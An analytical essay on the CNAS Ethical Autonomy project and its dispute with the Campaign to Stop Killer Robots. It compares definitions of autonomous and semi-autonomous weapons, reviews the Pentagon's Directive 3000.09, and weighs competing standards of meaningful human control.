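# The CNAS Ethical Autonomy Project and the Debate over Banning Autonomous Weapons

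## What were the CNAS project and the campaign for a ban?

In October 2014 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, began the Ethical Autonomy project, a research programme on autonomy in weapons. Eighteen months earlier a coalition of non-governmental organisations had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a treaty banning autonomous weapons before any army had them. CNAS's researchers did not endorse the ban. Governments still have to decide whether to prohibit these weapons, restrict them, or study them further first, and the disagreement between CNAS and the campaign bears on that choice.

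An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets that no human has specifically chosen. Writers on the subject usually classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding a target, choosing it and firing. With a human in the loop, a person chooses each target, as the crew of an armed drone does. With a human on the loop, the machine chooses while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine chooses without supervision after activation. A semi-autonomous weapon may automate much else, such as navigation, but leaves the choice of target to a person.

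The main forum for the international talks is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty to which member states can add protocols on particular weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a proposed ban, including the United States, Russia and China, the states best placed to build the weapons. Steve Goose, head of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, described the CCW in the journal Ethik und Militär in 2014 as slow and generally dominated by those three countries.

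### The call for a ban

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who had followed the issue since 2007, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that some scholars had wanted a ban since at least 2004. In 2010 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and philosophers, proposed a norm against autonomous weapons at a meeting in Berlin. Carpenter credited the British organisation Article 36 with the first call for an outright ban by a non-governmental organisation, and dated it to April 2012. Boillot (2013) gave the month as March in *Killer Robots*, a policy paper for Article 36.

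Representatives of seven organisations met in New York on 19 October 2012 to found the coalition, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). Human Rights Watch was its most important member. Carpenter's research had found that the presence or absence of Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross best explained why some weapons campaigns became prominent and others stayed marginal. A month after the meeting, Human Rights Watch published the campaign's founding argument.

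### The argument of *Losing Humanity*

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012. The report is about "fully autonomous weapons", a term that covers any weapon with a human out of the loop, and any weapon with a human nominally on the loop whose supervision is too limited to make a real difference.

The definition leaves out the automatic defences that several militaries already had. The American Phalanx, which the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, detects incoming missiles and fires on them with 20mm guns. By one expert's account, the operator of the land version has about half a second to overrule it. Human Rights Watch (2012) classed such systems as automatic, using a distinction from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. An automatic machine carries out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment,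 like a robot arm painting a car, while an autonomous one operates in an open environment and adjusts to what its sensors detect. This distinction does not fit Phalanx very well, because the Navy described it as searching, tracking and engaging "autonomously", and a ship under missile attack is a less structured environment than a car factory. A better reason for leniency, which Human Rights Watch also gave, is that these systems are defensive and shoot at munitions. Human Rights Watch still wanted them studied further, because operators tend to trust the machine and because shrapnel from a successful interception can kill people below.

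Human Rights Watch and the clinic argued that fully autonomous weapons could meet neither of two duties under the laws of war. Distinction obliges a soldier to tell civilians from combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military gain. Telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter means working out what the person intends. Goose later explained that people can do this largely because they can relate to others as fellow humans. There is no formula for proportionality, since a slight change in the facts can tip the balance, and the US Air Force has called proportionality "an inherently subjective determination". The organisations considered two technical remedies, algorithms that would analyse a combat situation quantitatively and "strong" artificial intelligence that would try to mimic human thought, but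 judged that neither would supply the missing human qualities. They added that the weapons would probably breach the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience".

Beyond their legal concerns, they worried that replacing soldiers with robots would remove a restraint on killing. Soldiers can feel compassion and refuse to fire on their own population, so an autocrat would find robots more dependable. Leaders who risked none of their own troops might also go to war more readily, leaving civilians to bear more of the harm. Supporters of the technology replied that robots feel no fear or anger either. These critics accepted that such emotions can lead to atrocities, but argued that empathy also saves lives and that a robot would have none.

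Another objection is the accountability gap. If a robot picks a target by itself and the attack is unlawful, blame could fall on the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot. Holding any of the first three liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and nobody can punish a robot. The authors concluded that the law would lose its power to deter, and victims would see no one held accountable.

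The report therefore recommended that states prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, by treaty and in national law, and that they review any technology that could lead to such weapons from the earliest stage of development. It also recommended that roboticists write a code of conduct for their own profession.

The weakest part of this argument is its flat prediction about what machines cannot do. In a comment on Carpenter's post, a reader named Mark asked how well soldiers themselves read intentions, and how anyone could know that a robot never would. Mark also opposed robotic warfare, but he thought a case built on harm to civilians would stall in disputes about the limits of artificial intelligence and lead to codes of ethics and cautious deployment rather than a treaty. Carpenter replied that campaigners choose the argument most likely to persuade the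 governments they are lobbying. That may be right as tactics, but progress in the technology could still weaken the claims about distinction and proportionality, though not the moral objection to letting a machine decide who dies.

### Why ban a weapon before it exists?

Human Rights Watch reported expert estimates that full autonomy was 20 to 30 years away, but it wanted a treaty at once, partly for political reasons. Goose said in the group's press release that once countries had invested in the technology, "it will become harder to persuade them to give it up". If one country acquired the weapons, others would feel they had to follow.

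By 2014 Goose had also conceded, in Ethik und Militär, that there was no proof engineers could never solve the problems. But there was equally no proof that they could, and Goose argued that under the precautionary principle the burden therefore falls on whoever wants to do the possibly harmful thing. This argument is stronger than a flat prediction that the problems can't be solved, although it works only for someone who already thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefits a ban would give up. Goose thought it did, because autonomy under human control could deliver the same military and humanitarian benefits.

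Goose argued for a ban rather than rules on use because a country that had the weapons would be tempted, in the heat of battle, to use them outside the places or missions the rules allowed. A ban could also cover development and production, whereas the laws of war govern only use. Bans also stigmatise weapons, which affects even states that never sign.

The precedent was a 1995 protocol to the CCW that prohibits blinding laser weapons. The United States and China had prototypes, but no one had fielded them. Washington and others resisted at first, but states came to accept the Red Cross's view that the weapons would cause unnecessary suffering, and to think their own forces would be better off if nobody had them. This supports the Campaign's case, because the same consensus forum had already banned a weapon before its first use, despite initial American opposition. The analogy is weaker on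 what to ban, because a blinding laser is one kind of device that causes one kind of injury, while autonomy is a way of choosing targets that engineers could build into almost any missile, ship or aircraft. Goose tried to reduce this difficulty by limiting the ban on research to technology that could serve only fully autonomous weapons, or that its developers explicitly intended for them.

### The Pentagon's directive

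On 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the first public policy of any country on autonomy in weapons. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also sorts weapons by the human's role, in categories that roughly match those of Human Rights Watch.

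| Human role | Human Rights Watch's term | Directive's term | What could go through ordinary procurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person selects the targets | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Lethal and non-lethal weapons alike |
| The weapon selects; a person supervises and can stop it | On the loop | Human-supervised autonomous | Local defence of manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, never with people as targets |
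| The weapon selects; no person intervenes | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment |

Anything outside the last column needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they check, among other things, that the weapon can finish an attack in the time its operators intend, or else break off or request further human input. They also check for a preliminary legal review and a plan to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including an adversary's countermeasures. Before fielding, they require the test results, adequate training for operators and a full legal review. In cases of "urgent military operational need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive all of these requirements except the legal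 review.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) welcomed the directive as "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, with the possibility of waivers. This is a misreading, because the department halted nothing. It let some weapons through the usual channels and sent the rest to more senior officials, who could approve them. This senior review was the normal route for such weapons, not a waiver. Human Rights Watch also took ten years as the outer limit of the restriction, but that was how long the directive could last without renewal. (The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has since replaced it.) Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, saw at first glance "a stony rejection" of the call for a ban and a presumption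 that the United States would go ahead. That is more accurate, though the directive did not commit the department to building such weapons, since the review could end in refusal.

Human Rights Watch's other complaints were better founded. The department had not said what an "appropriate" level of judgment was, or whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons would meet it. Realistic testing against an enemy who adapts is very hard to arrange. The directive also did not bind the CIA, which was carrying out its own drone strikes.

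### From London to Geneva

The Campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, with a steering committee of nine organisations and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch as coordinator. It demanded that states ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, by treaty and in national law, before any existed. Its reasons were largely those of *Losing Humanity*, but it put more weight on a robotic arms race and on Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams's argument that such weapons would cross a moral line. Sharkey also warned that opponents could hack, jam or fool the machines.

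Diplomats took up the issue faster than usual. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, asked governments to adopt national moratoria on autonomous weapons until international discussions could take place. That November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 CCW states agreed to hold a meeting of experts, which opened in Geneva in May 2014. In a statement there, Human Rights Watch (2014) welcomed the fact that no state had spoken of a military necessity for the weapons, but only "a handful" had backed a ban. The organisation hoped instead for an emerging consensus on "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36 had put forward the year before and that still had no agreed meaning.

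### The CNAS project

CNAS joined this debate in late October 2014. (Its launch release, CNAS (2014), dated the first CCW talks to May 2013, a year too early.) The project had three co-directors. Ben FitzGerald ran CNAS's technology and national security programme. Michael Horowitz was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and an adjunct fellow at CNAS. Paul Scharre directed CNAS's 20YY Warfare Initiative, on the future of war. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation funded the project, as Horowitz and Scharre (2015) acknowledged in the first working paper.

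CNAS said it wanted to help "states, activists, academics and militaries" grapple with autonomy in future weapons. Its stated goal was to balance ethics, strategic stability (a situation in which rivals have little reason to strike first), technological opportunities and "future warfighting needs". Including military needs set CNAS apart from the Campaign because it left open the possibility that some autonomous weapons might be worth having.

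The release promised reports, public events and a clearinghouse for research "produced by all sides". The main publications were short and came quickly:

- *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper of 13 February 2015, in which Horowitz and Scharre set out to clarify what an autonomous weapon is before anyone took up the legal and moral questions.
- A second working paper by Horowitz and Scharre, in March 2015, on meaningful human control.
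- A primer by Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler for delegates to the UN talks.
- *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, of 29 February 2016, in which Scharre examined the potential for catastrophic accidents.

The project's website also had a long bibliography with links to the Campaign, Human Rights Watch and Article 36, as well as the Pentagon's directive, so CNAS at least partly kept its promise to serve all sides.

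Scharre, one of the project's three staff members, had led the Defense Department working group that drafted Directive 3000.09. In *New CNAS Program on Autonomous Weapons*, Matthew Waxman (2014), a Columbia law professor who had held senior posts at the Pentagon, recommended watching the project closely because CNAS had "such strong links through its leadership and fellows" to the department. He meant this as a reason to take the work seriously, but a campaigner could as easily take it as a reason for suspicion, since Scharre had helped write the policy that the Campaign wanted a treaty to override.

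## Why did the project decline to endorse a ban?

CNAS's researchers thought the campaigners were demanding a treaty before anyone had worked out what it should cover. Horowitz and Scharre set out this view most fully in their working paper of February 2015, where they wrote that calling for a binding ban before understanding the weapons was "putting the cart before the horse". They asked what autonomy is, which weapons already had it, and what would be different about an autonomous weapon.

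### The argument from existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre defined autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. They argued that people who call one machine "more autonomous" than another may mean any of three things: its relationship to a human controller, who can be in, on or out of the loop; its complexity, which ranges from a tripwire to software that learns; or the task it performs. A mine and a toaster are equally simple, and both work without a human once someone has set them, but the mine's task is to kill people. A sophisticated missile may still depend on a person to choose its target. Autonomy therefore has no single scale, and it is more useful to ask which tasks the machine has taken over. For weapons, they settled on the task of choosing specific targets.

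Militaries had automated many of the other tasks long before. In the Second World War the German Zaunkönig ("Wren") torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. It was the first guided munition, a weapon that corrects its own course towards a target or point that a human has chosen. Submarine crews found a ship and aimed the torpedo at it, rather than firing it into the open sea to search for a target.

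This idea of choosing is harder to apply to modern air combat. A pilot firing at long range never sees the enemy aircraft, only what a computer reports from radar and other signals. Some missiles fly to a point in space before they switch on their seekers, carry no data about the particular aircraft, and attack whatever fits their parameters. The pilot can't call them back. Horowitz and Scharre still counted the pilot as choosing the target, because the pilot times and aims the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in the seeker's view.

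They also found that at least 30 states had, or were developing, supervised defences such as Phalanx, the American Patriot and the Dutch Goalkeeper. These fire at missiles, rockets and aircraft, not people. Their operators are on site and can physically disable them, though perhaps not before the first mistaken shot.

The authors concluded from this history that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons was "almost certainly wrong", because it would miss the new thing that campaigners feared. The point about novelty is fair, but it does not show that the older weapons are harmless. States have also banned weapons after long use, including antipersonnel landmines.

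### Where the project drew the line

The working paper has three definitions:

- An **autonomous weapon system** is meant, after activation, to choose and attack targets that no human has specifically decided to engage.
- A **human-supervised autonomous weapon system** does the same, but operators can monitor it and halt it.
- A **semi-autonomous weapon** automates one or more targeting functions, but its users intend it to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has decided to engage.

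The test in the Pentagon's directive was whether a human operator had "selected" the target. Horowitz and Scharre referred to a human decision instead, because some critics had argued that a homing missile "selects" a target whenever its seeker locks on. They replied that this would make the whole debate "a lot of fuss for nothing", since autonomous weapons would already be some seventy years old.

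They illustrated the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons with two weapons that both destroy radars. At its top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, the American high-speed anti-radiation missile (HARM) covers its maximum range of 90 kilometres in about four and a half minutes. The Israeli Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, which takes at least 2.7 hours. A crew that fires a HARM without knowing of a radar will probably waste it. A Harpy's crew can send it to search a wide area and dive into any radar that meets its criteria, including one the crew didn't know about. The HARM is therefore semi-autonomous, while the Harpy is a loitering munition and an autonomous weapon, even though its sensor need not be more sophisticated than the HARM's.

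The example works because the two numbers are so far apart, but it doesn't supply a threshold. If an engineer built a missile that could stay up for twenty minutes, only its owners' intended use would settle which kind it was. Horowitz and Scharre accepted this and urged readers to examine a weapon's doctrine and procedures as well as its specifications. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* similarly argues that, under the directive, technical capacity alone does not necessarily settle whether a weapon is autonomous. This is workable for a defence ministry sorting its own projects, since it knows its own plans, but it is a serious weakness in a treaty because inspectors can measure a missile's endurance and have no way to measure its owner's intentions.

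The definition also fails Horowitz and Scharre's own test in one respect, because it counts the supervised defences of those 30 or so states as autonomous weapons. They called these defences a "notable exception" because militaries used them in a very restricted way. That is sensible, but it means that even a careful definition needed a list of exceptions.

### Did the campaigners lack a definition?

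Horowitz and Scharre complained that activists had not offered a clear definition or made clear what they wanted to ban. On the day the paper came out, Scharre told a reporter that the organisations had "leapt to conclusions" and that nobody was sure what a killer robot was, according to CNAS's *Before Anyone Bans Killer Robots, We Have to Define What They Are* (2015). Yet Horowitz and Scharre recommended their own basic definition partly because it "essentially mirrors" those of several organisations, including the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch.

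The complaint is hard to reconcile with the recommendation. *Losing Humanity* had described robots that select targets and use force without human input. Goose's *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, published in Ethik und Militär in 2014, gave much the same description. The Campaign was still using it the next year, when Wareham's *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, CCW Annual Meeting* (2015) asked for a ban on weapons that would select targets and use force "without further human intervention". However, none of these descriptions makes clear whether a missile that finds its target after launch "selects" it. The Pentagon's directive classed such a missile as semi-autonomous if crews used it in a way that maximized the chance of its finding only targets that a human had selected. The complaint was therefore fair about borderline weapons, but the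 campaigners had been clear about the central cases.

The project had made a sharper accusation three months earlier, when Scharre and Horowitz (2014) wrote in a Politico article, *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that some activists were pushing to ban precision-guided munitions along with "the sci-fi robot warriors of the future". They thought this would be a mistake, because such munitions had greatly reduced civilian casualties. An air force that can hit one floor of a building doesn't need to carpet-bomb the city around it. Politico ran the article under the headline "Do Killer Robots Save Lives?" The same day, Horowitz and Scharre (2014) pointed out in a note to readers, *Are “precision-guided munitions” really “killer robots”?*, that authors don't choose their headlines, and called the issues "important and worthy of debate".

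The benefit they described came from weapons whose targets people had chosen, so it is not evidence that weapons choosing their own targets would bring the same benefit. The accusation also does not fit the Campaign well. Goose had written that existing "precursors" that kept a degree of human control, such as South Korea's sentry robot and Britain's Taranis aircraft, were not the Campaign's target, though states should examine them carefully. He added that the Campaign did not necessarily oppose more autonomy in weapons. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reports the Campaign's assurance that a ban would not cover anti-missile defences. The accusation is better supported by the standards for human control that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed in May 2014. Horowitz and Scharre argued that these standards, strictly applied, would outlaw weapons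 going back to the catapult.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, released an open letter from researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics. Its signatories, who included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". In a CNAS press note, *The Open Letter on the Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2015) raised two good questions about this wording. He asked who decides which weapons are offensive, since most countries have ministries of "defense, not offense", and what meaningful human control requires. He also asked how one defines an autonomous weapon, but the letter defined such weapons as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* quoted that definition, and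 Scharre had used almost the same words at the start of his note. He nonetheless welcomed the letter as "a valuable step forward".

### A postponement, but an open-ended one

None of these texts permanently rules out a ban. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler 2014), a briefing for CCW delegates, asked states to hold another round of talks and clarify their terms, and took no position on a treaty. The working paper praised activists for raising the issue and asked for better understanding "before deciding on a path forward", which leaves a ban as one option.

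CNAS did make two arguments that would still apply after more study. Its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Technical Issues* (2015) said that even if a ban largely succeeded, some states would probably keep developing the weapons and might one day deploy them. Its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) rejected arguments for a ban that rest on the current state of technology, because technology changes. The 2016 argument is a good answer to the claim that machines can't tell civilians from combatants, but it does not address the moral objection. The 2015 argument applies to nearly every arms treaty, and states have still found several of those treaties worthwhile.

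Horowitz and Scharre named no test for when states would understand the weapons well enough to decide whether to ban them. Postponing the decision has the same practical effect as opposing a ban for as long as the postponement lasts. Campaigners mainly feared that governments would use the time to invest in weapons they would then refuse to give up.

### Does the line hold?

Mark Gubrud, the physicist who had seen "a stony rejection" of a ban in the Pentagon's directive, had argued with Horowitz and Scharre before the working paper appeared, and they sharpened their definition partly in reply. He was still not satisfied. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Gubrud (2015) pointed out that the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon every technical ability of an autonomous one, so long as a human selects the target. But it hardly explains whether the human must specify the target by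 name, type, location or behaviour, or who chooses if the weapon finds several targets and can hit only one. Gubrud expected militaries to answer these questions more loosely as the technology improved. He thought the new wording changed little, because even the Terminator might count as semi-autonomous if a human nominated its victim. Horowitz and Scharre could accept that result, since a machine sent after one named person does have a human-chosen target, however alarming it may be in other ways.

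Gubrud's stronger example was a real weapon, Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. According to the company's video, the missile can avoid unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, identify the one ship it will attack and plan its approach, all while out of contact with any human. *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014) described a 2013 test off California in which an experimental missile cut communication with its operators halfway to its destination, decided which of three ships to attack, and struck an unmanned freighter. The Pentagon classified the Lockheed Martin missile as semi-autonomous, so it did not need the senior review required for autonomous weapons.

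The project's definition gives an answer here, but only to someone who knows what the crew did, and outsiders don't. If the crew designated a particular ship and the missile only had to find it, the missile is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its software. If they set it to sink any warship of a certain type, it is autonomous. The definition also allows semi-autonomous weapons to engage "specific groups" of targets. A commander who marks a whole fleet for attack has chosen a group, and a missile that picks one ship out of it would arguably still be semi-autonomous. Horowitz and Scharre did not say how large or scattered a group could be, so Gubrud's objection succeeds on this point.

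He also disagreed with their reserving the word "decision" for humans. A missile approaching an unknown ship scores its sensor readings against a stored description and attacks if the match is good enough. It would never attack if it required complete certainty, so a human may choose a cruiser and the missile may hit a cruise liner. This shows that choosing the target guarantees less than it seems to, though it doesn't refute a definition based on what the users intend. In a March 2026 interview recorded in Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz gave a similar example of a semi-autonomous missile that switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, even though the radar may be on top of a school.

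Gubrud proposed calling any weapon autonomous if it completes an attack without further human intervention. This definition covers the Wren and most homing missiles, which he accepted because "the fuss is not about the past, it is about the future". A treaty could then list what it permits. It could exempt missiles that fly to fixed coordinates, and allow automatic defences subject to human supervision, limited range and no autonomous return fire. Where a weapon did almost everything itself, an accountable operator would have to approve each engagement, and an encrypted record would let others verify it. He would ban outright, or at least strictly limit, weapons that hunt for targets, including the anti-ship missile. This approach is easier to apply than a test of intentions, but the dispute would then be over the list, with states bargaining over every weapon they wanted to keep. Gubrud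 welcomed the bargaining. In an email that Etopia News published in March 2015, he also criticised campaigners who talked only about future robots, because the arms race was already under way in weapons the Pentagon called semi-autonomous.

Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, called the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons a "distinction without difference" in Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (2015). Her post came out a month before the working paper and was about the Pentagon's definition, which did not say who the "operator" was. If the programmer who picks a weapon's training data counts as an operator, a military could call almost anything semi-autonomous. Roff noted that people still classed the Harpy as semi-autonomous because a human had chosen hostile radars as its targets in advance. The project's definition mostly avoids this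 problem, because choosing a type of target or a set of training data is not the same as deciding to attack a specific radar, and so Horowitz and Scharre classed the Harpy as autonomous.

Roff later drew a different line. In a second Bulletin article, Roff (2016), in *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, argued that a weapon scanning for a radar signal is hunting a target that a human has already selected, and is therefore only automatic. Truly autonomous weapons can learn and change their intermediate goals while deployed. She wanted to ban those and regulate the sophisticated automatic ones. The three schemes classify the same weapons very differently:

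| Weapon | Horowitz and Scharre | Gubrud | Roff (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, but a treaty could exempt existing types | Automatic |
| Supervised missile defence | Human-supervised autonomous | Autonomous, allowed within limits | Automatic |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous, to be banned or strictly limited | Automatic, to be regulated |

Such wide disagreement among specialists supports the project's claim that the terms were unsettled. But it isn't a reason for waiting, because Gubrud and Roff each knew what they wanted to prohibit.

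### Must a definition come first?

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with the Harvard clinic, answers sixteen objections to a ban, including the demand for a definition. It replies that treaty negotiators usually settle definitions last. The first draft of the Mine Ban Treaty borrowed its definition of an antipersonnel mine from an earlier protocol, and delegates were still debating it at the final conference. States began the cluster munitions talks by committing to prohibit those "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and decided at the end which munitions that covered. The negotiators on blinding lasers also started with only the basic elements of a definition.

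This is the best reply to the image of the cart and the horse, and it shows that states can negotiate without first agreeing on a precise definition. But negotiators need rough agreement on the subject, and Human Rights Watch overstated how much there was. It reported that most states that had made public statements agreed on the basic elements: the weapons did not yet exist, would be lethal or weaponised, and would lack human control, increasingly understood as control over selecting and engaging targets. But the Harpy already existed, and on the project's reading it selected and engaged its own targets. CNAS's *Postgame* (2015) reported that states at the April 2015 meeting held "widely divergent views" on what autonomous weapons were. Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* also considers the lack of a definition a major obstacle, to regulation as much as to a ban.

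Human Rights Watch answered the objection that a ban was premature by arguing that better technology would not close the accountability gap, remove the moral objection or prevent an arms race. It also warned that militaries might field the weapons too early and correct them only after they had failed in some unforeseen situation and harmed civilians. Like Goose, it invoked the precautionary principle, and it counted the expense of negotiating and implementing a treaty as the only cost of a ban. It argued that semi-autonomous weapons could supply many of the benefits that a ban would give up.

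That argument depends on the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that Gubrud and Roff attacked. Human Rights Watch promised that a ban would not cover semi-autonomous weapons, but its example was remote-controlled drones, which are easy to classify. It did not say how it would classify the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. It also preferred a ban to regulation because a ban would be simpler to enforce, since any use of a fully autonomous weapon would be unlawful and nobody would have to judge each use against a set of conditions. But if the same missile can be autonomous on one mission and semi-autonomous on the next, monitors would still have to find out for each attack whether a human had chosen the target.

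## How much human control and how much risk did each side accept?

A treaty could avoid classifying weapons by setting a rule for people instead. Article 36's *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems* (2014) proposed requiring humans to keep meaningful control over every individual attack. Any weapon whose users could not keep that control would be unlawful, whatever its makers called it. The effect of this rule depends on what "meaningful" requires, and by March 2015 there were three competing answers.

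### Three standards of control

Article 36 set out its version in an April 2013 paper on British policy. A defence minister had just assured Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Boillot pointed out that the military's doctrine was less strict, since it held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensor data, provided that the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. The minister's promise also excluded very little, because a person would set the mission parameters for even a fully autonomous weapon. Boillot therefore asked for human control over each attack. One attack could include several target objects, but control would stop being meaningful if the weapon went on to further attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target, the context and the likely effects.

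At the Geneva meeting in May 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) proposed a stricter standard of human control than the CNAS project did the following March. In the CNAS primer, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) based their standard on the weapons that armies already used.

| | Article 36 (2013) | ICRAC (2014) | CNAS project (2015) |
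|---|---|---|---|
| What the human must know | Adequate information on the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the mission and the weapon's effects | Everything relevant about the target area, including changes since the planning stage | Enough about the target, weapon and context to judge whether the attack is lawful |
| What the human must do | Start the attack by a positive action | Think actively about the attack, with enough time to weigh the target and the likely harm | Make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon |
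| Means to call off the attack | No requirement | Required, and rapid | No requirement |
| Accountability | A requirement in itself | Not on the list | Expected to follow from informed decisions |
| Testing and training | Not on the list | Not on the list | Required |

Horowitz and Scharre began with a case, citing the philosopher Peter Asaro, that everyone would agree lacks meaningful human control. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. A fighter pilot firing at long range, an example from their first paper, also depends on a computer's report and may have only seconds to decide. But the pilot, they argued, combines that report with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. On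 this view, a person can have meaningful control without seeing the target or steering the missile.

They found that people exercise the same kind of judgment at different points in modern warfare. Soldiers storming a building may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant, while their commanders have time to think before sending them in. The operators of a supervised missile defence system exercise this judgment by setting the rules of engagement and deciding when to switch the system on or off.

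The CNAS project also drew on this survey to object that ICRAC's standards would outlaw the catapult. ICRAC's first condition was "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", which no catapult crew ever had. The standards also required a way to call off an attack, which is impossible once a catapult has thrown its rock. The project preferred Article 36's standard of "adequate" information.

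The catapult example is a sound objection to ICRAC's wording, but not to its whole purpose. A catapult's rock lands within seconds, so little can change before it hits, whereas a loitering munition may search for hours, during which a bus full of civilians can park beside the target radar. The longer a weapon is in the air, the stronger the reason to be able to stop it. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* partly meet the objection by requiring full awareness only "at the time of initiating a specific attack". But they still require a rapid means of aborting the attack, which many homing missiles could not provide.

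Horowitz and Scharre also asked what meaningful human control would add to the laws of war. On one reading, it adds no new duty and is only a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing rules. On the other, which they called "maximalist", it is a further rule, and a weapon that could obey every existing law would still be illegal if humans lacked meaningful control over it. Supporters of the second view have to name a problem that existing law leaves unsolved. Horowitz and Scharre listed three candidates from the debate: the accountability gap, the moral claim that humans should make certain judgments even if machines could make them lawfully, and the danger that a weapon that is legal when it works could fail disastrously.

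In April 2015, CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* presented the three components of meaningful human control to delegates, but took no position on whether the concept was "useful or necessary" or whether the CCW should adopt it.

In practice the project's standard is closer to the first reading, because the operator needs only enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful. It doesn't require a human to choose the specific target. A commander who sends a Harpy over empty desert, knowing that only enemy radars operate there, could meet all three conditions. But nobody knows before launch which radar the Harpy will find, so the commander would probably fail Article 36's test, which requires information on why "any specific object" is a target. The project's standard therefore accepts some autonomous weapons that Article 36's would exclude.

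### Can past practice set the standard?

The ban's supporters agreed with the project that a person who only presses a button on cue does not have meaningful control. In *Meaningful Human Control*, Roff and Moyes traced the concept to two premises: that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that someone who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control. The two sides disagreed about the wide range of cases between that person and a soldier using a sword.

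In their 2016 memorandum *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) argued that humans should control the selection and engagement of targets in each attack, "not simply overall operations", and that only a prohibition could guarantee this. They argued that such control would also close the accountability gap, because a commander who chose when the weapon fired on a target could face direct liability.

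They had their own account of past practice, in which states had given up weapons partly because nobody could control them:

- A Hague convention of 1907 allowed unanchored contact mines at sea only if they became harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control.
- The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off, but not a Claymore mine that a soldier watches and detonates by remote control.
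- In 1969 the UN General Assembly declared the use of chemical and biological weapons contrary to international law, partly because their effects are "often uncontrollable and unpredictable".

The Claymore is the most useful of these precedents because the same device is legal or illegal depending on whether a person decides to set it off. Gas and germs are a poorer match because their danger is that they spread after release, whereas an autonomous weapon's explosion may be quite small but in the wrong place.

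Some of this history counts against the project, and its method also has a problem. Horowitz and Scharre took weapons in ordinary use, treated their users as having meaningful control, and identified what the cases had in common. Nearly every existing weapon will meet a standard derived this way. That makes the standard practical, which matters when states have to agree to it, but it cannot show that the existing degree of control is good enough. One of their own examples suggests that it is not. They included supervised air defences among the weapons under meaningful control, but a footnote gives the American Patriot system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, as a real-world case of the accountability gap.

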